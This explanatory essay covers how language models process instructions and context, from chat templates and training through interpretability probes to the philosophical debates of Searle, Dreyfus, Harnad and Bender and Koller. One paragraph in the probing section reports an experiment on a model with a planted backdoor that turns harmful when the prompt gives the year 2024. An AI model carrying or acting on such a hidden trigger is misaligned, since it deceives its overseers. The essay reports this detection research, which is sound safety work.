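# How language models interpret instructions and context without a lived world

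## What a language model is given, and what a person already has

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Assistants like ChatGPT and Claude are built on such networks, and people direct them in ordinary language, which leaves a great deal unsaid. A human listener fills the gaps by drawing on a lived world of surroundings, a body, a history, habits and concerns. The model has only its input and what it retains from training. Since the first programs carried out typed commands around 1970, philosophers, linguists and computer scientists have argued about how a machine interprets instructions without a lived world, and whether the result deserves to be called understanding.

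A friend who is minding a flat finds a note on the kitchen table: "Water the plants while I'm away." The friend knows much that the note leaves out. The plants are the ones in this flat, including the balcony, and not the neighbour's. The fern needs water every few days and the cactus hardly any. "Water" means using the can to wet the soil without letting water run onto the parquet. The plastic orchid in the bathroom needs no water. The job ends when the owner comes home, and the balcony boxes can wait if it rains all week. The unstated reason for the request is that the owner wants to come back to living plants. A friend who keeps this in mind can also deal with unforeseen problems, such as aphids.

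Philosophers call this unspoken knowledge the background. A speaker leaves it out because any competent listener will supply it. Some of it is general, such as the fact that cacti need little water, and some is specific to this household, such as the fact that the orchid is plastic. A language model can learn the general facts from text because people often write about cacti, but it can't learn about this orchid that way because nobody has written about it.

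### The request as the model receives it

The owner could also type the same six words to an assistant that can open irrigation valves. The company that sells the assistant has put its own instructions, called the system prompt, before anything the user writes, and the user usually can't see them. Software joins the system prompt and the user's words into one continuous text and adds role markers, special symbols that show where each message begins and ends and whose it is. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, a chat model only continues this text, as any language model would.

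The markers are conventions that each model learns in training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same original model but were trained with different markers, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes such models perform drastically worse. In many formats, the last marker opens the assistant's turn. If it is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, for example by adding a line about feeding the cat.

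OpenAI's documentation for its gpt-oss models describes one such format. A system message comes first, with the model's name, the date its knowledge ends and the current date. It is followed by a "developer" message, which holds what most people mean by the system prompt, and then the user's message. The text then stops at the start of an assistant message. If the model writes a call to a tool, such as a weather service, outside software runs the tool and adds the result to the sequence as another message. In OpenAI's example, the result is a short piece of text that gives "sunny" as true and the temperature as 20, and a moisture reading from the fern's pot would arrive the same way.

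In machine learning, "context" means everything the model receives before it answers: the system prompt, the conversation, tool results and any images. A person following instructions, such as a house-sitter, rarely needs to be told the date, but Claude's web and mobile apps state it in the system prompt at the start of every conversation, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*.

The network receives text as numbers, not letters. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each one with its number in that vocabulary. Common words tend to stay whole, and rarer ones are often split. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) shows a tokenizer that keeps "beautiful" and "summer" intact but splits the city name Leiden into "Lei" and "den". In OpenAI's format, the sentence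 "2 + 2 = 4." becomes 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13. The digit 2 is token 17 and the digit 4 is token 19, so the numbers are only labels, and adding them gives nothing useful. The marker that opens a message also has a number, 200006.

Each token number then selects a long list of numbers, and the network reworks these lists layer by layer. The values at each layer and token are the model's activations. In the standard design, the transformer, every layer adds two contributions to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of such networks, write the step as

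$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the activations after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the running total once the attention term is in. Attention (Attn) moves information between positions, so that the list at "plants" can come to carry something from the word "cactus" forty tokens earlier. The MLP, a small network that treats each position separately, transforms what has gathered there and often retrieves stored facts.

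After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The language model DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens, according to SemiAnalysis. Right after the assistant marker, "Sure" might get a high probability and "parquet" almost none. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next. None of these steps includes an observation of the orchid in the bathroom unless a photograph or a tool supplies one.

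### Where the model's habits come from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction for the next token with the actual one, and slightly adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that govern all its computations) to make the actual token more probable. In symbols, it raises the sum of $\log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$ over the tokens $u_i$ of the text, where $k$ is the number of preceding tokens in view and $\Theta$ stands for the weights. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens. SemiAnalysis puts the pretraining of DeepSeek V4 at more than 32 trillion tokens. A collection that large surely includes plant-care guides, notes to house-sitters and complaints about succulents killed by overwatering.

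A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It continues text and has no particular tendency to follow instructions in the text. Given only the line about the plants, it might add "and the spare key is under the mat", which is a plausible way for such a note to continue but doesn't help with the plants.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model further on sample instructions paired with good responses, and van Duijn and colleagues also place tool-use training at this stage. Preference tuning follows. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network learns to approximate people's judgments of answers, and the model then learns to produce answers that this network scores highly. For code and mathematics, an automatic checker can supply the reward instead, +1 for a correct result and −1 for a wrong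 one. Human judges draw on their own background when they rate answers. Most of them will find an answer that recommends watering a plastic orchid silly, and training can pass that judgment on to the model without the experience behind it.

### Reading the activations

A model's replies are weak evidence of what goes on inside it, so researchers also examine its activations directly. Their simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict one piece of information from the activations. A linear probe does this by computing a weighted sum of the activations at some layer. For example, researchers could collect a thousand short texts about houseplants, half of them about plastic ones, record the activations at the word "plant" in each, and train a probe to distinguish plastic plants from living ones. If the probe succeeds on texts it wasn't trained on, the activations contain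 information about whether the plant is plastic.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. Activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, as Barez and colleagues point out. The probe may also have detected something that merely goes along with plastic plants, such as talk of dusting. As a safeguard, researchers train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. A small difference means that the first probe's accuracy may come from its own flexibility. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

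Information present in a model's activations can be enough to detect a defect without explaining how the defect works. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a planted defect that made it behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. The researchers built a detector from the average difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to a question about doing something dangerous. It separated the two conditions almost perfectly, scoring above 99 percent on a standard measure (AUROC), although none of the examples used to build it contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

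Activation patching tests whether particular activations help cause a model's answer. The experimenter runs the model on one text, copies some of its activations, and pastes them into the matching place in a run on another text. Suppose the first text describes a plastic fern and the second a living one, and the model normally outputs "water it" for the second. If pasting changes the output to "leave it alone", the pasted activations helped cause the new answer. The experimenter measures the effect as the change in a score, such as how much more likely the model is to output "water" than "leave". In an example that Barez and colleagues reproduce, the experimenter copies activations from the words "United Kingdom" into a separate prompt about a country's largest city. If the model then outputs "London", the copied activations contained information about the country.

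Patching also has limits. Activations may matter even when patching them leaves the answer unchanged, because networks often carry the same information along several routes. Patching can also push the network into a state it never reaches in normal use, which makes its output hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues estimate that the components researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour together typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in it.

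### Context and co-text

The engineers' use of "context" hides a difference between the model's position and the house-sitter's. The philosopher Durt (2025) tries to restore it in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text*. He keeps "context" for the broad sense, which includes the world that people experience and live in, and uses the linguists' term "co-text" for the words around a word. "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, and the surrounding words may not show which, because that can depend on the speaker and the occasion. Durt argues that a language model has only co-text, which is just one part of context for a human reader. A child can learn the word "cat" from a single example because cats are already part of the child's world, as perhaps is the game of pointing at things and naming them.

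Durt concludes that models do not understand language, but he also rejects the view that they only parrot it. Training extracts patterns from language that people used in the midst of their lives, so context shapes those patterns throughout. He therefore asks how far work on co-text can compensate for missing context, and concludes that it can do so remarkably far. That fits the general part of the house-sitter's knowledge well, but it fits the orchid badly unless someone mentions it.

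His premise that models have direct access only to written text is true only of some, since many current models also train on images and many use tools. NVIDIA lists text as DeepSeek V4 Pro's only kind of input, but recommends the model for work with tools. In August 2026 DeepSeek released an experimental version of a sister model, V4 Flash, that reads images. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek debuts multimodal language model competitive with Opus 4.8* reports that it beat the text-only original on six of seven text-based tests. Other changes between the two versions may account for some of that improvement.

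Experiments that vary only the training data suggest that training on images has little effect on a model's general ability with text. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) trained models of six sizes on 250 billion tokens of text, and some of them also on up to 75 billion tokens of mixed images and text. Average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks hardly differed. The models trained on images did better on one group of text-only questions, and their lead grew with model size. The paper attributes this lead to spatial and relational structure learned from the images. These models had at most 3 billion parameters, a small fraction of the largest systems' size, so the effect could be different at full scale. *More Than Seeing* (2026), which compared training with and without the visual content, also found performance on pure text nearly unchanged. In *Beyond Language Modeling*,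 Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) added video, including video conditioned on actions, which comes a little closer to what a body provides. They found that vision needs far more data than language does.

Durt doubts that sensors and motors would change the model's position, because they would only give it more data to relate to other data, which is more co-text. He is right about the mechanics. In *More Than Seeing*, a single layer turns patches of each image into lists of numbers that go into the same sequence as the words. But the signals that travel from an eye to a brain are data too, so this point is not enough on its own. His argument depends mainly on another claim, that things and dealings with other people already mean something to a baby before it has any words.

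### Four questions about one request

People who disagree about whether a model "understands" the request about the plants may be disagreeing about any of four things. The first is reference, meaning whether "the plants" in the model's reply refers to the pots on that windowsill, or to anything outside language. The second is whether the network represents the situation, so that a researcher could recover from its activations that the owner is away and the soil is drying out. The third is how an instruction takes effect. "Water the plants" can be a user's request or a line quoted from a novel, and something in the network has to treat the first as a task and the second as a quotation. The fourth is where the unstated part of the request comes from. It could come from the pretraining text, the people who judged answers, whoever wrote the system prompt, or the user, who may read more into a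 vague reply than is there.

Whether a model represents a situation, whether its words refer to anything, and whether it can carry out an instruction are largely separate questions. A reader can follow a novel closely although the house in it does not exist, and a model might likewise represent a flat in detail while its words refer to nothing. A sprinkler on a timer carries out an instruction without representing the lawn. Probes and patching can help show what a network represents and how instructions work in it. They help much less with reference, because the same text would produce the same activations even if the flat and plants it describes did not exist.

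## 1969–1990: programs that obeyed typed orders, and the case that they lacked a background

*Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes one of the first programs to carry out orders in ordinary English. Terry Winograd wrote the program as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It is known as SHRDLU, the name he gave to the robot in it. The robot existed only on a display screen, as a hand above a table with a box, some blocks and some pyramids. The program had a vocabulary of about 200 words and took 5 to 20 seconds to process each sentence.

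Earlier programs had mostly rearranged words. ELIZA, an imitation of a psychotherapist, turned the user's sentence into a question, and if the sentence contained "mother" it could ask to hear more about the family. Winograd illustrated what such methods miss with a sentence in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence. Here "they" means the councilmen, but if the reason is changed to "they" advocated revolution, it means the women. A program translating the sentence into French has to choose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun, and because grammar doesn't determine which is right, the program needs some knowledge of what councilmen are usually like.

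### One order about blocks

The first order in Winograd's sample dialogue is "pick up a big red block", and a green block is standing on the red one. The program looks up each word in its dictionary, and its grammar groups "a big red block" into one unit. Another routine turns this unit into a search of the program's database for an object that is a block, is red and is big. The database holds entries such as `(#COLOR :BOX #WHITE)`, which gives the colour of the box, and `(#AT :B5 (400 600 200))`, which gives the position of object B5 on three axes that run from 0 to 1200. The program compares the sizes of two objects by adding up the three dimensions of each.

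Picking something up means grasping it and raising the hand. The grasping routine checks that the hand can lift the object, puts down anything the hand already holds, clears the top of the object, moves the hand there and takes hold. Here the green block is in the way. The routine for removing an obstacle tries the table first, so another routine uses the stored sizes and positions to calculate where the table has room. Moving the green block means grasping it, so the grasping routine calls itself, this time for a block with nothing on top. The resulting plan consists of three elementary actions: moving the hand, grasping and letting go. The program plans the whole sequence before the hand moves, and if a step is impossible, it backs up and tries another way. Then the hand moves on the screen and the program prints "OK".

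The program also uses its database to resolve ambiguities. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could refer to a pyramid that already stands on a block, but the program drops this reading because the scene contains no such pyramid. Told to "grasp the pyramid" when there are three, it replies that it doesn't understand which one the user means. It also records its goals, so it eventually answers "because you asked me to" if a user keeps asking why it picked up a pyramid.

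All this worked because Winograd could write down everything that mattered about the blocks. The program starts with complete data on their shapes, sizes, colours and positions, so it can contradict a user who says there were five blocks to the left of the box. He also simplified the world to make it easy to describe. Objects never rotate, and each one rests on whatever lies directly below its centre of gravity, so the program can't recognise that two pillars hold up a bridge. Even in this small world, its knowledge had gaps. A child who has played with blocks would know whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, but the program answers that it doesn't know, because the scene offers no example.

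To handle the house-sitter's note the same way, a programmer would need entries for the fern, the parquet, the weather and the plastic orchid, and a routine for aphids.

### The frame problem

A program that plans also has to work out what its actions leave unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into this in 1969, when they tried to prove in formal logic that one person could reach another by telephone. The proof failed until they added that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the phone book. With $n$ possible actions and $m$ facts that can change, a programmer might have to write $m \times n$ such statements. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

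In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Dennett gave the example of a programmer having to state that a blue block is still blue after someone moves it. The programmer has to repeat this for picking up, giving and every other action. A general rule that blue things stay blue would fail, because somebody may paint them. Dennett's story of three robots shows how things can go wrong under the seemingly easier assumption that an action changes only what its definition mentions.

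The first robot, R1, needs to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 has in its memory that the bomb is on the wagon too, but doesn't infer that the bomb will come out with the battery. Its designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. R1D1 has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many turns the wheels will make, when the bomb explodes. The designers teach the next model, R2D1, to sort consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

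SHRDLU avoided R1's accident because Winograd had dealt with the problem in advance, though only for blocks. His grasping routine clears off each block before lifting it, so nothing on top can be carried along with it.

McCarthy and Hayes meant the frame problem as a narrow one about logical notation. Dennett uses the name for the broader problem of how an agent can bring the right part of its knowledge to bear in time without checking all of it. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it similarly, as the difficulty of explaining how a system that works without magic can be sensitive to what is relevant in a given context. Better knowledge would not remove the difficulty. Dennett imagines that R1D1 has a correct probability for every effect of every action, including 0.997 for the bomb staying on the wagon when the wagon moves. The robot still has to find that number among all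 the others before the bomb goes off.

Rules about relevance don't help a purely deductive system either. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky pointed out that adding an axiom to such a system only lets it prove more. It would still derive all the useless conclusions, and would also derive that they are useless. Minsky and Roger Schank tried stereotypes instead, which Schank called scripts. A script for restaurants describes what normally happens there, so the program can take most things for granted and attend to departures from the pattern. Dennett thought that this worked well as long as events followed the expected pattern. When they didn't, such programs could not recover gracefully or learn from their errors, so a designer had to patch them.

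### What "cut" leaves out

The philosopher John Searle, in his essay "Literal Meaning", gave a reason to doubt that programmers could write down the missing knowledge, however much time and storage they had. He argued that even the literal meaning of a sentence applies only against a background of assumptions. Many philosophers and linguists held instead that a sentence has a literal meaning in a "zero context", apart from any occasion on which somebody uses it.

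Searle's best-known example is the word "cut". *The Limits of Expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) quotes it at length. Someone told to cut the grass has not obeyed if they stab it with a knife, nor has someone told to cut the cake if they run over it with a lawnmower. Yet "cut" is literal in both orders, and Searle denies that it is ambiguous. The difference comes from what people know about lawns and cakes. That knowledge can also shift. Recanati describes a business that slices grass into strips to sell to customers who want a lawn in a hurry, where a knife might be the right way to cut the grass.

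A programmer couldn't add all the missing assumptions to the order, because there is no definite number of them. In Searle's other example, a customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes takes it for granted that the steak won't arrive at his house, in his pockets or encased in concrete. Any assumption he does spell out takes more words, which need a background of their own. If he asks for the steak "on the table", he still assumes that nobody will put it under the tablecloth.

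The linguist Jerrold Katz took the opposite view, that people leave things unsaid mainly to save time and could always say them in full. In his example, "Thank God, he's gone" replaces a long sentence about a man who has asked a stupid question and left the room. Searle had written in 1969 that whatever can be meant can be said, and he denied that his later view conflicted with this principle. Recanati finds the two incompatible if the principle is taken at face value. If Katz is right, the background is a very long text that a programmer could in principle type in. On Searle's later view, the background is a set of capacities that are not themselves representations, so no text could be the same thing as the background.

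### The Chinese Room

Searle aimed a separate and much more famous argument at Schank's scripts in the same period. Given a story about a man who gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of a restaurant without paying, Schank's program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although this detail isn't in the story. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, asks what it would be like to do what the program does.

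He imagines being locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and its characters are meaningless squiggles to him. People outside hand him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching it to the first, then a third with more English rules that tell him which characters to hand back. He recognises the characters only by their shapes. Without his knowledge, the people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions". They call the rules "a program" and the characters he hands back "answers". After some practice, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English just as well.

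Searle understands the English stories but none of the Chinese ones, even though with the Chinese he does everything a computer does when it runs the program. He argues that running a program, whatever the program is, is therefore not enough for understanding. A program has syntax, which is rules about the shapes of symbols, but no semantics, so its symbols are not about anything. He applies this to SHRDLU and ELIZA by name, and to any computer simulation of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the argument's wider target as functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by the material it is made of.

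According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the system made up of him, the rules, the scratch paper and the stored characters does. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The system would then be a part of him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Defenders can reply that his memory now holds two separate subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle says that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which.

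Searle's last answer assumes what he has to prove. The man who has memorised the rules can answer questions in Chinese about the burnt hamburger that he couldn't answer in English, so introspection may not reveal everything about the process he is running. Searle in turn accuses his opponents of begging the question, because they infer understanding from right answers, and his example challenges that inference. The thought experiment makes it very plausible that the man understands no Chinese, but it does much less to settle whether the system does.

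In the robot reply, the computer is inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle answers that this already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and follows the rules as before. He also denies that a program would understand Chinese if it copied every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagines a man reproducing the same pattern by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, and argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

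Searle accepted that machines can think, because he regarded people as such machines. He held that brains produce understanding through their physical and chemical powers, and that a machine would need equivalent powers to understand. Martians made of different stuff might have them. He did not say which powers these are, so his account gives engineers little to build or test.

### Skill, stakes and commitments

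Hubert Dreyfus, a colleague of Searle's at Berkeley, rejected the idea that the background consists of facts. His *What Computers Can't Do* appeared in 1972, soon after SHRDLU. In *The Dreyfus-Searle Debate on Welterkennen*, Masís explains Dreyfus's case through the distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. Designers of expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s interviewed doctors and chemists and turned what they said into rules. Dreyfus thought these rules could capture only what experts were able to put into words, which left out most of their ability.

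Dreyfus and his brother Stuart supported this with a five-stage account of how people acquire a skill. A novice applies rules that ignore the situation. An advanced beginner starts to notice features that no rule mentioned. A competent performer has a goal and chooses a plan. A proficient performer sees at once what matters, having met many similar situations, and then decides what to do. An expert usually acts without having to decide. The expert can distinguish far more kinds of situation than there are words for, so the rules describe the novice better than they describe the expert.

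Masís adds a Cold War story from Margaret Boden, a historian of AI. A computer system reported a menacing object on the horizon, and a nuclear alert followed. Somebody reflected that the Soviet government hadn't been making unusual threats lately, and people overrode the computer. The object turned out to be the rising moon. The people showed good judgment, but the fact they relied on is easy to state in a sentence. The computer lacked a way to tell that this fact mattered, so the example supports Dennett's version of the problem at least as well as Dreyfus's.

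According to Wheeler, Dreyfus traces the frame problem partly to the assumption that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour. Dennett agrees that many of Dreyfus's complaints relate to the frame problem, but he thinks people face it too. Someone making a turkey sandwich at midnight isn't aware of consulting any facts, but would act differently if told that the turkey was poisoned or the knife was too weak to spread mayonnaise. The person must therefore be using information about turkeys and knives without noticing it. Dreyfus describes well what skill feels like, but a theory of how skill works could still involve information the expert is never aware of.

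The philosopher John Haugeland thought computers lacked something else, a life that can go well or badly. In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979) he discussed a speaker who leaves a raincoat in the bathtub "because it was still wet". Readers know that "it" is the raincoat, since a wet bathtub would be no reason to put a raincoat there. More knowledge might be enough for this sort of common sense, but many stories depend on shame, loyalty or the fear of death, and Haugeland argued that a reader can follow those only by having such a life. The trouble with artificial intelligence, he wrote, is that "computers don't give a damn". A critic can object that people follow stories about troubles they have never had, such as exile or a shipwreck. Haugeland would answer that these readers still care how their own lives go, and draw on that to understand the story.

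Winograd later sided with the critics. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores rejected the research programme that had produced SHRDLU. Drawing on Heidegger, as Dreyfus had, they argued that a programmer who represents a domain decides in advance which objects and properties it contains, so the program cannot take account of anything else. They describe someone who asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless to a thirsty person, and a database of the refrigerator's contents does not show why the person asked.

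Winograd and Flores also argued that language does more than describe. When people promise, request or assert something, they take on commitments that others can hold them to. Winograd and Flores believed that a computer can't take on commitments, so it doesn't really take part in conversation. They recommended building software that helps people track their commitments to one another.

### A dictionary without a first language

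Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, accepted much of Searle's criticism but looked for a way to overcome the problem it raised. He asked how the meanings of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself, instead of depending on the people who interpret them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each entry explains unknown characters with more unknown characters. A person who already speaks another language might work out the meanings by drawing on that language and on knowledge of the world, as scholars do when they decipher an ancient script, but someone learning a first language from the dictionary alone would have nothing to draw on.

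*The Symbol Grounding Problem* sketches a remedy that builds meaning up from the senses. A system first forms "iconic representations", copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sense organs. From these it extracts "categorical representations", which keep only the features that set one category apart from others, such as those that distinguish horses from cows. The system may detect some of these features innately and learns to detect others. The names of the categories become its elementary symbols. New symbols can then get their meaning from old ones. A system that can recognise horses and stripes, for example, can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes. Harnad thought that neural networks, then returning to fashion, were well suited to learning the categories.

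Harnad's design is more specific than the robot reply that Searle rejected. The camera in Searle's robot only delivers more arbitrary characters, whereas Harnad's design limits what the system can do with the symbol "horse" by tying it to a detector that responds to the shapes of horses. Engineers could try to build such a system, though Searle and Harnad could still dispute whether its symbols would have meaning or would only be better connected.

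### If the machine learns from text

Nobody gives a language model rules about blocks or restaurants, and this changes the frame problem most of all. The model has no list of axioms to search, and it doesn't take longer to calculate the next token when its weights hold more facts about wagons, so it doesn't get stuck as R2D1 did. It also learns from its prediction errors without a designer's help, as Dennett had demanded, at least until training stops. But it can still repeat R1's mistake of knowing a fact without using it in the plan. In 2026, for example, many models advised people to walk to a nearby car wash, failing to account for the need to bring the car.

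Searle's point about "cut" is about sentences, so it doesn't depend on rules. If he is right, no text can spell out the whole background, but text may still carry traces of it. People often write about mowing lawns and slicing cakes, and a system that predicts their words has to learn the difference between these kinds of cutting even if nobody states it. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the background leaves such traces, since Searle's argument doesn't settle this.

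The Chinese Room argument applies to a learned program exactly as it does to a written one. The man would receive numbers instead of characters, multiply and add them according to English instructions, and understand as little as before. The systems reply is also as strong as it was. But Searle located whatever understanding a computer seems to have in the minds of its programmers and users, and that part of his account needs changing. It fit Schank's program because Schank had written the restaurant script himself, but the programmers of a language model have written nothing about hamburgers. The model's output about them derives from text written by millions of other people, which is close to Durt's point that human lives shape the patterns in text.

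Dreyfus's criticism of rules applies much more to expert systems than to neural networks. A network need not store its abilities as sentences, and it learns from a vast number of examples, more as an expert does than as a novice with a handbook. But those examples are text. Someone learning to drive gets instant feedback from the road, whereas a model that reads about driving gets feedback only on its guesses about words. The "blindness" that worried Winograd and Flores has also changed, since no programmer chooses the model's categories beforehand. Their argument about commitment still holds. If an assistant promises to water the plants and a fern dies, the owner will complain to the company that runs the assistant. Haugeland's objection still holds too, because training changes what a model predicts but gives it no evident stake in what happens.

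Harnad's problem applies almost exactly to a model trained only on text, and he has applied it to chatbots himself since 2023. His dictionary is a poor analogy for the training data, though, because that data includes people using words in stories, quarrels, recipes and instructions as well as defining them. The model still has no first language to help it decipher the text. Training on photographs comes closer to his remedy, if the model's use of "cactus" comes to depend on features it has extracted from pictures of cacti.

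## From 2020: whether text alone can teach meaning

By 2019, networks trained to predict text were improving quickly on tests of reading comprehension, and some researchers wrote that these models understood language. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) objected that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives. Their argument applies Harnad's point about the Chinese dictionary to language models.

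It depends on two definitions. Form is whatever anyone can observe of language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to convey or bring about by using language. Each pair $(e, i)$ in $M$ joins an expression to an intent it can evoke, and understanding $e$ means recovering $i$. In the house-sitter's case, $e$ is the line about the plants and $i$ is roughly the owner's wish to come home to living plants. A second relation pairs expressions with their conventional meanings, which stay the same whoever uses them. Listeners infer the intent from the conventional meaning, the situation and their guesses about the speaker's mind. If a photographer asks someone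 to "do a Napoleon", the person has to infer that this means tucking a hand inside a coat. Bender and Koller argue that text alone contains too little information to learn either relation.

### The octopus on the cable

In their best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at detecting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

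The octopus handles small talk well, since its replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends B instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because A reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to offer.

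Bender and Koller gave the same emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick, run to the store and wait there until the bear had gone. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six and ten. They argued that no pure language model could do this sum.

That prediction soon failed. GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI trained in the same way and presented in the same year, could add two-digit numbers, and today's assistants can give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller had accepted that a system without meaning might score well on tests that don't require perfection, so these successes don't refute their main claim, but they do show that the octopus is a poor guide to what a text predictor can write.

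### From "trained on form" to "cannot learn meaning"

The premise of the argument is true almost by definition. If text is form, and meaning relates form to something else, then the training data contains no pairs $(e, i)$. But the conclusion also requires that nobody could infer the pairs from the expressions, and the definitions don't establish that. Bender and Koller describe the islanders' messages as a projection of their intents into linguistic form. A shadow is also a projection, and someone who sees an object's shadows from enough angles can often work out its shape. We therefore need mathematics and experiments to find out how much of the relation a learner can recover from text.

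The octopus story also treats two abilities as one. The first is giving good advice in words. The octopus is bad at this partly because it has read only two people's letters, whereas a language model has read survival guides and reports of bear attacks. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people constantly say new things and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that the octopus can only store replies, not compose new ones from what it has learned. The second ability is picking out a coconut from a row of objects. Bender and Koller are right that more messages of the same kind wouldn't help with this, because none of them shows the octopus a coconut.

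"Climbing towards NLU" also cites research on how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and toddlers pick up a new word from someone who is looking at the same thing as they are, but not from a speaker hidden behind a screen. These findings are good evidence about children but weaker evidence about a language model, which receives trillions of tokens and might get by without help that a child needs.

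Translation is a harder case for Bender and Koller. Other researchers had built systems that learned to translate between two languages from separate collections of text in each, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller concede that if such systems became as good as those trained on translated examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They respond that accurate translation might not require understanding.

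In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model that trains on all the Java code shared on GitHub and then has to run a program. They think it would fail, because code doesn't show what happens when a computer runs it. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should produce. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That is a large concession, because ordinary text is full of comparable statements, such as "The plant in the bathroom is an orchid", where two descriptions fit the same object.

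Bender and Koller also exempt systems that learn from more than form, such as photographs or pairs of texts that people have labelled. Their claim therefore applies to base models trained on text alone and hardly covers current assistants, whose training includes human judgments and often images. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that even a text-only model could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

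### What assertions can teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the dispute about unit tests into mathematics. Their imaginary learner gets more help than any text would give it. It may ask whether two expressions, $e$ and $e'$, have the same value in a context $\kappa$, and it always gets a correct answer:

$$\aleph_L(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } [\![e \mid \kappa]\!]_L = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!]_L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

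The double brackets stand for the value of an expression in the language $L$. After a finite number of queries, the learner has to produce a representation of each expression. The learner has "emulated" the language if a second program, which can't make queries, can always determine from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context.

In a toy language of whole numbers and plus signs, the expressions "2+6" and "4+4" both have the value 8 wherever they occur. Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if all its expressions keep their values like this, and they prove that a learner can emulate every such language. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries each one until it finds a match. It stops at "8" and stores that string's position in the list. For "4+4" it stops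 at the same position, so a second program that compares the two positions reports that the sums are equal. The learner can therefore identify which expressions have the same value without access to the value itself.

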